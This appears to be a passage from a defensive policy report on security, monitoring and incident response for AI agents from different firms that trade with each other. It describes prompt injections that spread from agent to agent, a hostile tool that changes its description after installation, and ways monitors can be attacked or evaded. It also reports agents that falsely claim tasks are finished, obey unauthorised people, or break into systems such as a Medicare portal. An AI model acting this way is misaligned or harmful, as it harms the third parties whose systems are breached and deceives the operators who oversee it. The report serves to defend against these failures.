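| Let a person refuse a tool call | MCP | Should |
| Publish the agent's name, skills and addresses | A2A | Must |
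| Publish the provider, login methods and a signature | A2A | Optional |
| Show callers only the tasks they may see | A2A | Must |

Even a requirement worded as "must" relies on developers to follow it, because nobody checks conformity before two programs connect. The NSA notes that, according to MCP's documentation, the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA also found that many MCP implementations have no authentication.

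Some of the NSA's May 2026 criticisms, which addressed the November 2025 version, are now out of date. The agency warned that an attacker who stole a session identifier could impersonate a legitimate client. The July version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now has to carry its own credentials. A similar problem can still arise when a server needs to remember a half-finished order, because it now gives the agent a reference, such as a basket number, to send with later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises servers to check the caller's permission each time they receive such a reference. If the supplier's developer skips that check, anyone who learns the basket number can add to the order.

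Another of the NSA's criticisms still applies. A user typically approves a tool once, and the tool's operator can later change what it does without asking again. Researchers demonstrated the danger by connecting an agent to a trustworthy tool for WhatsApp, the messaging service, and to a hostile tool from another provider. The hostile tool had a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description caused the agent to take the user's messages from the trustworthy tool and expose them. Under MCP, the agent's software is supposed to distrust a provider's notes about its tool's behaviour unless the provider is trusted. However, the model still has to read a description of what the tool is for, and that description can contain hostile text.

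### What a fixed format can check

Many of the errors in ordinary messages occur because the receiving agent guesses missing details. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to use a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would find two fields empty and ask for the missing information.

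A fixed format, or schema, lets ordinary software make that check before a model reads anything. For the valve order, the schema can require a whole number of valves above zero, a real date, a price and an order number. It can also cap the quantity at 1,000, so that a typing error does not lead to an order for 40,000. Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs among the most effective technical investments for multi-agent systems. They also quote GitHub's engineers, who attribute unreliable handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability".

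The check enforces only the rules in the schema. In JSON Schema, the format language MCP uses, a schema accepts extra fields unless it explicitly forbids them. Without such a rule, an order with an added field called "special_instructions" would pass, and the sales agent's model might read it. Even in a strict schema, the "notes" field has to accept ordinary language so that the agents can mention the gatehouse, which means it can also carry a hostile instruction.

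A valid message can still be wrong. If the purchasing agent orders 400 valves when the plant needs 40, both numbers satisfy the schema. The manufacturer could catch the error by comparing the order with its production plan, but the supplier can't because it doesn't have the plan.

### One field with two meanings

The word "deadline" in the order causes a subtler failure. The manufacturer means the day the valves arrive at the factory, but the supplier's system uses the same field for the last day goods may leave its warehouse. Both firms accept "2026-11-20" as a valid date. The valves leave on Friday 20 November and reach the factory on Monday, after the production line has stopped. Each agent followed its own firm's definition, and every signature and permission was valid.

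Renaming the field to "delivery date" may not help, because under some of the International Chamber of Commerce's standard trade terms, the seller has delivered the goods once it hands them to the carrier. A name like "arrives_at_factory_by" is harder to misread, especially with a time zone and a written definition that both firms have accepted. EDIFACT, a United Nations standard for business messages from the 1980s, has separate codes for the requested delivery date and the requested shipment date. Firms whose agents use established forms like these can rely on definitions that trade specialists have already debated.

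Reid and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification instead of silently filling a gap. This works for an empty field, but here neither agent has a reason to ask, because "deadline" looks clear to both. A better safeguard is for the sales agent to confirm that the goods leave on 20 November and arrive on 23 November, since repeating "deadline: 20 November" would not show how it had interpreted the word. Software at the manufacturer can then compare the arrival date with the production plan.

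### How common such failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides the most cited evidence on failures between cooperating agents. Human experts read about 150 records of complete runs, adding and merging categories until no new kind of failure appeared, and ended with a list of 14 types. Annotators who then applied the list independently reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model used the same list to label more than 1,600 runs from seven open-source systems, including ChatDev and Magentic-One, on tasks such as programming and mathematics.

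About one in three failures was a breakdown between agents. Reid and colleagues list cases where an agent's actions did not match its stated reasoning, the agents drifted off the task, an agent failed to ask for clarification, or an agent withheld information another needed. System design faults, such as badly specified roles, made up a larger share. The rest were failures to check the result.

The figure is a share of the failures that the labelling found, so it does not measure how often a system fails, and one run can contain several failures. A model did most of the labelling and may have made systematic mistakes. Deciding that an agent "withheld" something also requires a judgement about what it should have said. The study tested research software on set tasks, but Reid and colleagues use it to support a statement about agentic deployments. All the agents in each system also worked towards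 one goal, whereas a supplier's agent may withhold information as part of its job.

Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the proportion due to poor communication could rise or fall. If models improve at programming faster than at asking questions, communication failures will become rarer but make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Reid and colleagues describe a separate study by Barrak that supports their concern about handoffs, though it is not a replication. In a chain of a planning agent, an executing agent and a reviewing agent, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

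### How hostile instructions spread

To spread between agents, a hostile text must instruct each agent both to do something harmful and to include the whole text in its next message. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated this in *Prompt Infection* (2024), using groups of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. After one agent read an outside document containing the text, the instruction copied itself from agent to agent. Because the agents had different tools, the attack could use one to fetch private data and another to send it out. Both models are old. Once compromised, the more capable one carried out the hostile steps more precisely.

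Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many agents receive it and how many of them obey. Suppose each agent that obeys sends the text to five others. If 10% of recipients obey, each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, and the spread dies out. If 30% obey, the average is 1.5, and the spread grows until it runs out of new agents. Limiting each agent to three contacts would lower that average to 0.9, so the spread would die out. Real networks are less regular, but the calculation shows why limiting contacts can help even if nobody improves the models.

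In its guidance, the NSA tells organisations to treat every output that one agent passes to another as untrusted, even when it comes from a component they have already vetted.

Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in public posts on Moltbook, about 2.6% of the posts they sampled. An attempt succeeds only if an agent reads the post, its model follows the injected instructions, the agent has the access needed to carry them out, and no outside check stops the action. Many agents may never have seen the posts. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites an analysis that found only about 12% of Moltbook's registered agents were active. The injection count supports treating public text as hostile, but a firm cannot use it to estimate its chance of a breach.

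*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) reports how agents behaved when they had e-mail accounts, a chat server, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble. In the eleven cases the paper describes, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and damaged their own systems. Some accepted a false identity, and unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

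The researchers selected these examples, did not count how often the agents behaved properly, and had no comparison group. The examples therefore show that such failures occur with realistic tools, but not how often. The false reports may be the most useful finding for communication between firms. If the freight agent writes "lorry booked", the purchasing agent should look up the booking in the haulier's system before it releases the goods.

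### Controls and who has to adopt them

A monitored channel sends all of an agent's messages through a gateway, a program that inspects them and can block them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway for MCP. The gateway keeps lists of allowed and forbidden tools and blocks a call whenever one of its own components fails. It also compares each tool's definition with a stored earlier version. This could catch a tool like the hostile one in the WhatsApp demonstration if the comparison covers the tool's description as well as its fields.

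The July version of MCP makes gateways simpler to build. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request over the web now carries the tool's name outside the body of the message, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest. It still has to read the body to detect problems in the details of a request, such as an order for 40,000 valves. The NSA considers proxies that understand MCP to be limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. Controlling a channel also does little if the agent can open another, as the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in did.

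The NSA therefore also recommends an outgoing filter that permits connections only to listed addresses. The purchasing agent can then reach the supplier and the freight firm but not an attacker's server. The list has to use addresses or keys because names are unreliable. Under MCP, two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves can have the same name. Attackers have exploited such collisions to run their own code in place of the genuine tool.

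A contact list makes the manufacturer's agent less useful, since the agent can't approach a cheaper supplier until someone adds that supplier to the list. It also doesn't protect against a listed supplier whose own agent has been compromised. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by keeping separate lists for separate tasks, so that an agent connected to an unfamiliar supplier isn't connected to the payroll system at the same time.

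Origin marks show where a message came from. Lee and Tiwari tested a simple version called LLM tagging, which puts a marker before each message to tell the receiving model that another agent wrote it. Combined with other defences, the marker substantially reduced the spread of malicious prompts. But the marker is only text, so a model can ignore it. CaMeL instead keeps its labels in ordinary software, which checks them before each action.

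A mark on a message between firms needs a signature, or the sender can write anything in it. The NSA recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to sensitive MCP messages. The supplier could then reject an altered order or a second copy of an old one. But the freight agent could still quote a stranger's hostile text in a validly signed message.

Joint testing is the only one of these controls likely to catch the "deadline" error before it costs money. Each firm's own tests use its own definition, so both sets of tests pass. In a joint test, the firms connect trial copies of their agents and follow an order through to a simulated arrival date. They can also deliberately drop a confirmation, leave a field empty, or plant a harmless instruction in the notes to see which agent repeats it. Any firm can replace its model soon after a test, so the firms have to repeat the tests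 after major changes.

| Control | What the manufacturer can do alone | What it needs from the other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored channel | Inspect and block its own agent's messages | Access to what their agents do next |
| List of permitted contacts | Restrict whom its own agent can reach | Limits on whom their agents can reach |
| Origin marks | Mark all outside text as untrusted | Signatures on their messages |
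| Joint testing | Test against stand-ins it has built | Trial copies of their real agents |
| Agreed definitions | Name its own fields clearly | Use of the same definitions |

The manufacturer should probably begin with the gateway and the contact list, which it can install without anyone else's consent. Both limit what an attack can do to the manufacturer's systems. Dealing with misunderstandings requires the other firms' cooperation, which a large buyer can get more easily than a small one.

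### Open protocols or a central platform

The three firms could instead trade on one platform whose operator sets the message format, checks every order and decides who may join. The operator can define "deadline" once and reject any order without an arrival date. With open protocols, each pair of firms has to settle such details itself, because MCP and A2A specify how to carry an order but not what its fields mean.

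Open protocols are stronger on compatibility. Tyk lists Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow among A2A's supporters, so a firm can change vendors without rebuilding every connection. MCP's maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. That figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but a manufacturer adopting MCP will probably still find plenty of tools that work with it.

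Repairs are usually faster on a platform, because the operator can change its own servers overnight, while changes to an open protocol have to wait for its users to adopt them. MCP's policy gives developers at least twelve months before a deprecated feature is removed. The old way for agents' software to register with an authorisation server is now deprecated but still works. The delay protects firms whose purchasing would otherwise break without warning, but it also leaves weaker methods in use. The manufacturer can refuse those methods earlier on its own systems. Abandoned software is a worse problem, because a deprecation policy won't get it repaired, and the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers.

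Platforms and open protocols both have shared points of failure. Ruan reports that a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens. Anyone with a token could have posted as that agent, and its owner could have done nothing until the platform acted. An open protocol has no single store of tokens, but thousands of firms build on the same few software kits, so a flaw in one kit would reach all the firms using it at once. Open registries of tools have a related weakness. Ruan counts 1,184 malicious "skills", or add-on abilities, in an attack on the registry for OpenClaw agents, where anyone can publish without permission. Ruan works for a foundation in this field and argues for new institutions to govern it, but the attack still shows that an open registry needs someone to review what people publish.

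A platform also concentrates power. Its operator sees every price the manufacturer pays, can raise its fees once the suppliers have joined, and can exclude a firm that complains. The maintainers of an open protocol have some power too, but less. Large technology companies employ many of the people who maintain MCP and A2A, and both projects belong to the same foundation. If the maintainers made a change that favoured one vendor, other firms could keep using the old version or publish their own, but they would lose compatibility with everyone who accepted the change.

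A marketplace can combine the two by using A2A for its messages and adding stricter rules for its members, such as signed agent cards and a required arrival date. The manufacturer could then leave the marketplace with its purchasing agent largely unchanged. It would still lose its trading record there, unless the marketplace had agreed to let members take their records with them.

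## Monitoring, audit and incident response

Whether the three firms trade on a platform or over open protocols, some orders will go wrong. Someone then has to find out which agent caused the problem and whether it is still doing so. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed combining agent identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Real-time monitoring software examines an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. An activity log records what an agent received and did, so that investigators can read it afterwards.

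Chan and colleagues assigned most of this work to deployers, because a deployer's systems handle everything its agent reads and produces. That works less well when three firms are involved, since each deployer sees only its own agent's part of the transaction.

### Assembling the record of one order

Suppose the manufacturer's 400 valves weigh 240 kg, but the freight agent books a parcel courier that takes at most 30 kg, and the driver leaves without them. The relevant entries in the three firms' logs might look like this:

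| Time | Log | Entry for order PO-4471 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Manufacturer | Purchasing agent sends an order for 400 valves |
| 09:00:03 | Supplier | Sales agent receives the order |
| 09:00:05 | Supplier | Stock system returns a shipping weight of 240 kg |
| 09:00:09 | Supplier | Sales agent confirms the order, weight 24 kg |
| 09:00:10 | Manufacturer | Purchasing agent receives the confirmation, weight 24 kg |
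| 09:00:14 | Manufacturer | Purchasing agent requests transport for 24 kg |
| 09:00:15 | Freight firm | Freight agent receives the request, weight 24 kg |
| 09:00:21 | Freight firm | Freight agent books a parcel courier |

An investigator first collects every entry with the order number, so the agents must pass that number along with each message. She then pairs each sent message with the one the other firm received, which she can do by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from a message's text that change if the text does. If every pair matches, the messages arrived intact, and the error arose inside one of the firms. Here the weight changed between the stock system's reply and the sales agent's confirmation.

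Sorting the entries by these pairs is safer than sorting them by timestamp. If the supplier's clock runs ten seconds slow, its log will show the sales agent confirming the order before the manufacturer sent it.

The manufacturer's own log would show that the figure of 24 kg came from the supplier, but not whether the sales agent had garbled the weight or the stock system had held the wrong one. Chan and colleagues suggest that both deployers and the providers of tools, such as the stock system, keep logs. A deployer's log may better show how a tool affected the agent, while the provider's log may show more about the effects of the tool itself.

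Even a complete record may not show who was at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that the decisive step can be hard to identify. For example, the sales agent sent the wrong weight, but the purchasing agent could have noticed that a metal valve weighs more than 60 grams. Sometimes no single step is decisive, as when messages that were each proper on their own together revealed the manufacturer's parts shortage. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who is accountable for an outcome, such as the system's owner or the person authorized to approve its actions.

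### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The sales agent's explanation of why it wrote 24 kg could be false, even though asking for it would be the quickest way to investigate. The model would generate the explanation when asked, and a false one could be as fluent as a true one. If hostile text caused the error, that text may still be in the agent's context and influence the explanation too. Even a plain report that a task is finished can be false, as in *Agents of Chaos*.

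The reasoning an agent writes while working is more useful than an explanation it gives later. Reid and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not match the strategy the model actually follows. But the model does draw on it, and for some tasks can't reach the answer without writing certain steps down. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging how each agent interpreted what it received, which can help locate where a fabrication began. Investigators can use the reasoning and these logs as leads to check against other records.

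Running the agent again may not show what caused an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed how hard incidents are to reproduce, since an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

Stronger evidence comes from software whose records the agent cannot change, such as a gateway or a payment service. To reconstruct an agent's part in a transaction, an independent record needs at least:

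- The exact text the model received, including documents and tool results. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell a prompt injection from an uninstructed action.
- Every tool call the agent attempted and the tool's actual reply. This includes calls that a control refused, since they may show that the agent tried several routes before one worked.
- The copy of the agent that acted, its principal and the credential it used.
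- The versions of the model, its instructions and its tools at that moment.
- Any human approval, together with what the approver saw on the screen.
- A time and a sequence number.

Logging software can add to each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later deletion or edit breaks the chain. A firm that controls its whole log could still rebuild the chain after changing it, unless it had already given a recent fingerprint to someone else. Reid and colleagues propose that each firm sign the records of its own agents' actions and that a shared identity system link the firms' records. A signature commits a firm to its version of events, which the other firms can compare with theirs, though Reid and colleagues note that it does not prove that an action happened. If the freight firm never logged a booking, only the courier's records would reveal the omission.

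### What human reviewers can catch

Suppose the manufacturer's agents take 100,000 actions a month and staff check 1% of them at random. Staff then have a 1% chance of checking any given harmful action. If there are 50 harmful actions, the chance that staff see at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. To raise that to 95%, they would have to check nearly 6% of all actions, or about 5,800 a month. At two minutes each, these checks would take more than 190 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

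These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful action she sees. If she recognises 70% of them, the chance that a 1% sample catches at least one of the 50 falls to about 30%. She may also see a harmful action only after the goods have left.

Some harmful actions are far rarer than this. According to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A random 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the three, so a company looking for incidents this rare needs software that searches every record. The rate of one in 47,000 comes from hacking exercises and can't be used to estimate how often a purchasing agent would do harm.

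Random checks still help estimate how often common errors occur, and they can reveal problems that no rule covers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long each decision takes and how often reviewers overrule an agent. When the workload exceeds this limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

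One proposal for testing a company's reviewers with planted errors is to take some of the errors from past activity. The company first has people study each case with enough time to establish the right answer, then checks whether reviewers catch the error at their normal pace. Another proposal is to leave a share of the decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

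### Risk-based review and automatic stops

In risk-based review, people check the actions most likely to do serious damage. Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle low-stakes, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-stakes, irreversible or unfamiliar. A written rule misses whatever its author did not foresee, such as a large purchase split into orders below the review limit.

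A statistical monitor, which gives each action a risk score, can catch some cases that no rule covers, but it may also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of the manufacturer's 100,000 monthly actions are harmful, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then receive about 1,009 alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, they spend 84 hours a month on alarms that are almost all false, and they may start to dismiss them without looking. With a stricter threshold, the monitor might flag six of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Checking alarms would then take about nine hours a month, but the monitor would miss four harmful actions instead of one.

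The manufacturer can choose the monitor's threshold by comparing the consequences of a missed action with those of a false alarm. It should also keep sampling actions the monitor does not flag, or it will not learn what the monitor misses.

Some harms can be detected only by comparing agents from many firms. Chan and colleagues suggest combining information from several agents, and cite correlated price movements as a possible sign of collusion. A marketplace operator could watch for these movements, but a manufacturer buying valves sees only the quotes it receives. Correlated prices produce false alarms, because competing valve suppliers may all raise their prices when the price of brass goes up.

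People may respond too slowly even when an alarm is correct. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react. A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent as soon as some measure crosses a limit. Chan and colleagues propose a milder version that pauses an unusually large transaction until the deployer confirms that the user approves it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

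An automatic stop can fire when it shouldn't. If the manufacturer's limit is 60 orders an hour and its main supplier goes bankrupt, the purchasing agent may legitimately need to place 80 orders with other suppliers that morning. The stop would block the agent when the manufacturer needs it most. The stop can also fail to fire when it should, since an agent that places 59 harmful orders an hour never reaches the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep some limits secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them, but then honest firms can't plan around those limits either.

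Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent is stopped after ordering valves but before arranging transport, the manufacturer owes money for goods that nobody will collect. A safe stop therefore needs a procedure for finishing or cancelling work in progress.

Any sub-agents the agent has started may also keep running. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a controlling agent also shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails to arrive. The manufacturer can do both for its own agents, but it can only ask the freight firm to stop the freight agent.

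### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although deployers may use them too. According to CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they are particularly intended for systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards.

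The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies and controls, which can be explicit or implicit, define the scope of the task or keep people in charge of it. Because direction by an adversary counts as instruction, the agencies do not treat actions that result from an adversary's prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not cause one.

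If the purchasing agent splits an order to avoid a manager's approval, that is probably a control incident, even if nobody told it not to split orders. If it sends a payment to a criminal because of hidden text in an invoice, the hidden text is the primary cause, and the manufacturer has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Only the first case suggests that the agent may go beyond its task without an attacker.

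The classification sometimes depends on who wrote a text and why. An old e-mail in the manufacturer's files might tell a clerk to cancel all open orders. If the agent reads the e-mail and cancels them, it has obeyed text it should have treated as data, but no adversary was involved. By the agencies' definition, the action is uninstructed. The manufacturer can establish this only if it kept the text the model received.

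The definition also covers more than computer break-ins. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

### The ten practices

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting.

To prepare for incidents, the agencies advise operators to design technical controls (practice 1) and to get their organisation and staff ready to respond (practice 2). Most of the controls are familiar, such as least privilege, lists of permitted connections and ways to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies add that operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Many companies leave minor weaknesses in old systems because an attacker is unlikely to find or bother with them. An agent may try every route it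 can reach to finish its task, so a weakness such as a forgotten folder with open permissions is no longer minor.

An operator should also set criteria for judging an incident's severity, hold drills, bring in independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

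A law-firm analysis in the National Law Review describes the two detection practices. Operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network for unexpected activity (practice 3). They can also place "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so that any use of one shows that an agent has exceeded its bounds. This breadth of monitoring matters because, according to ExecutiveGov, the May workshop found that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions.

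They should also validate and secure the monitors (practice 4). A monitor is often a language model, so the output it reads from another agent can contain an attack on the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend testing monitors with simulated attacks and blocking agents' access to the monitoring software and its logs.

When an incident occurs, the operator should collect and analyse evidence (practice 5), including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), network logs, reasoning traces and refused tool calls. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. A manufacturer that rents its model cannot preserve the weights itself, so it would have to ask its vendor to do so before an update replaces them.

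The operator should also stop the activity (practice 6) by automatically shutting down the affected agents, pausing similar ones, revoking the credentials they obtained and removing any backdoors they created. Shutting down one computer may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services. The agencies also want operators to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. This closes a gap that an agent or attacker could use, but if the policy is to stop everything, an attacker can halt a company's purchasing just by disabling its monitor.

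**Recover.** Before restarting its agents, the operator should verify and strengthen containment (practice 7). It should rebuild the system from copies it knows to be clean, repair the weaknesses the agent exploited and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded actions against them. A replay is useful because a restarted agent might behave differently, but passing it does not show that the controls would stop another route to the same result. If the incident happened during training, the operator should ensure that recovery does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

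After an incident, the operator should coordinate with affected parties (practice 8). This includes telling the owners of any compromised system, even one used only to reach another target, and giving their responders timelines and transcripts. The operator should also notify the government (practice 9), and any voluntary report should describe and explain the unsanctioned actions as well as the compromised systems. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should share details publicly (practice 10), where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

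The practices build on NIST's advice for cybersecurity incidents, which responders have long used. Nobody has yet measured whether companies that follow the new parts have fewer or smaller incidents. The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from the incidents of summer 2026.

### From the Medicare access to the notice

In July 2026, around 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then reviewed its records of earlier runs and found that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent, an internal model, was researching public spending on medicine when it got past blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

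Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from e-mails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. With dates from two other news reports, the timeline is as follows:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
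| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff see the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to verify the weakness | 87 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have heard of it | 92 |
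| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the access in the United States. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, deleted data or kept access to the server. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, and the government has since asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. But the portal's owner did not know about the weakness for 83 days, and an attacker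 could have found it in that time.

OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 days, which were most of that time. Better monitoring might have shortened this period, but a duty to notify would not have helped. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already documented the incident. According to Albanese, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

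On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting what it calls model misalignment. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Announcing a weakness before its owner has repaired it would help attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the owner, who has to make the repair.

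OpenAI could discover the June access only because it had kept its records. It told the Australian government that its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Chan and colleagues note that real-time monitoring does not require stored logs, and that some business customers prefer not to have logs stored, for confidentiality. In 2024, one such option from Google kept logs for only 72 hours. Under that limit, no log of the Medicare access would have remained 54 days later.

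Keeping logs for a long time puts users' privacy at risk, because an agent's log can contain everything its user asked for. Chan and colleagues suggest recording more where the risk is higher and giving most readers only summaries. An investigator who needs records that identify a user would have to show a compelling reason or get approval from an independent adjudicator. Under this approach, the manufacturer might keep the full text behind every payment for years but delete routine price checks after a few weeks.

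The summer's incidents are weak evidence about how often agents do harm. Two companies found them by searching their own records, and they involved test or internal agents, some with fewer safeguards than public products. The incidents are better evidence about detection, since both companies found break-ins later, by reviewing old runs, instead of stopping them at the time.

### Whether the practices help those affected

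Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the ten practices do not protect the organisations that agents break into. Ariel Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that stands to gain customers if potential victims feel unprotected. He is right that the practices are meant for companies like OpenAI, since the agencies state the intended audience themselves. The practices mention organisations like Services Australia mainly as parties to inform.

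An operator that followed practice 8 would have told Services Australia about the access and offered its responders a timeline and transcripts. This goes further than NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop. The slides define incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body, so a company could satisfy the definition without telling the affected system's owner.

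But the practices are voluntary, and neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions a deadline for notifying affected parties. An operator could wait 29 days and still claim to have followed practice 8. The reporting channel in practice 2 would not have helped either, because it lets outsiders report an incident to the operator, and Services Australia learned of the access from OpenAI.

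The definition of a control incident also suits operators better than victims. If the purchasing agent breaks into the supplier's stock system, the supplier must make the same repairs whether the agent acted uninstructed or because of a prompt injection. The supplier usually cannot tell which happened, because the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs. NIST may cover some of this in its general incident guidance. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to update that guidance and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

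A victim also has to judge what the operator tells it. Parnes argues that an agent's own account is a claim, not evidence, and the same caution applies to an operator's summary of what its agent did. OpenAI wrote that its model had created a small test file on the server, and Services Australia also stated that the agent had written files there. The second statement confirms the first if Services Australia found the files in its own logs, but not if it was only repeating the e-mail. To check such claims, an organisation has to keep its own record of what visitors do on its systems.

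The recipient also needs to notice the warning. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for government services, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. An unexpected message about a break-in by an AI agent could easily be mistaken for another hoax. The manufacturer and its supplier can exchange names and telephone numbers before their agents start trading, but OpenAI and Services Australia had no such relationship before the agent reached the portal.

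## Rules for agents that belong to different organisations

A manufacturer can't inspect its supplier's sales agent, and neither firm can stop a freight company's agent. But before their agents trade, the firms can agree on whom to call in an emergency, what an order commits each of them to, who may cancel it and for how long, whose records count in a dispute, and who pays for a mistake. If they trade through a platform, its operator can enforce some of these terms in software.

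### Agents, agreement and infrastructure

Reid and colleagues divide the controls in the federated setting by who can apply them. Each deployer governs its own agent. The organisations are also bound by an agreement, which is either a contract they negotiate or terms set by a platform. Finally, the shared software that carries their messages and payments can act on an agent even though only its deployer knows how it is designed. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

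| Failure | What the deployer can do | What the agreement can require | What the infrastructure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent places an order that nobody authorised | Have a person approve large orders | A shared definition of "place order" | Hold the order for a time before it becomes final |
| A sales agent lies about its stock | Have a person approve deals that are hard to undo | Standards of conduct and a dispute procedure | Show buyers the agent's past conduct |
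| Sellers' agents keep prices high together | Review its agent's messages and reasoning | The same review by every seller | Look for matching price moves across the market |
| Confidential data reaches a firm with no right to it | Send placeholders instead of names and account numbers | A joint plan for responding to leaks | Little, once the data has left |

The deployers' own controls are not enough in the price-fixing case, because collusion usually benefits the firms whose agents collude, at their customers' expense. A supplier that polices its own agent gives up profit that its competitors keep, so the governance agreement has to impose the same duty on all suppliers. Shared resources create a similar problem, since a firm that limits its agent's use of them loses out to firms that don't.

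An agreement cannot stop a firm from breaking it, and the firm faces consequences only later, if at all. Infrastructure can intervene before harm occurs, but only in interactions that pass through it. For example, if two suppliers' sales agents agree on prices by e-mail, the platform receives only the resulting quotes.

### A disputed order

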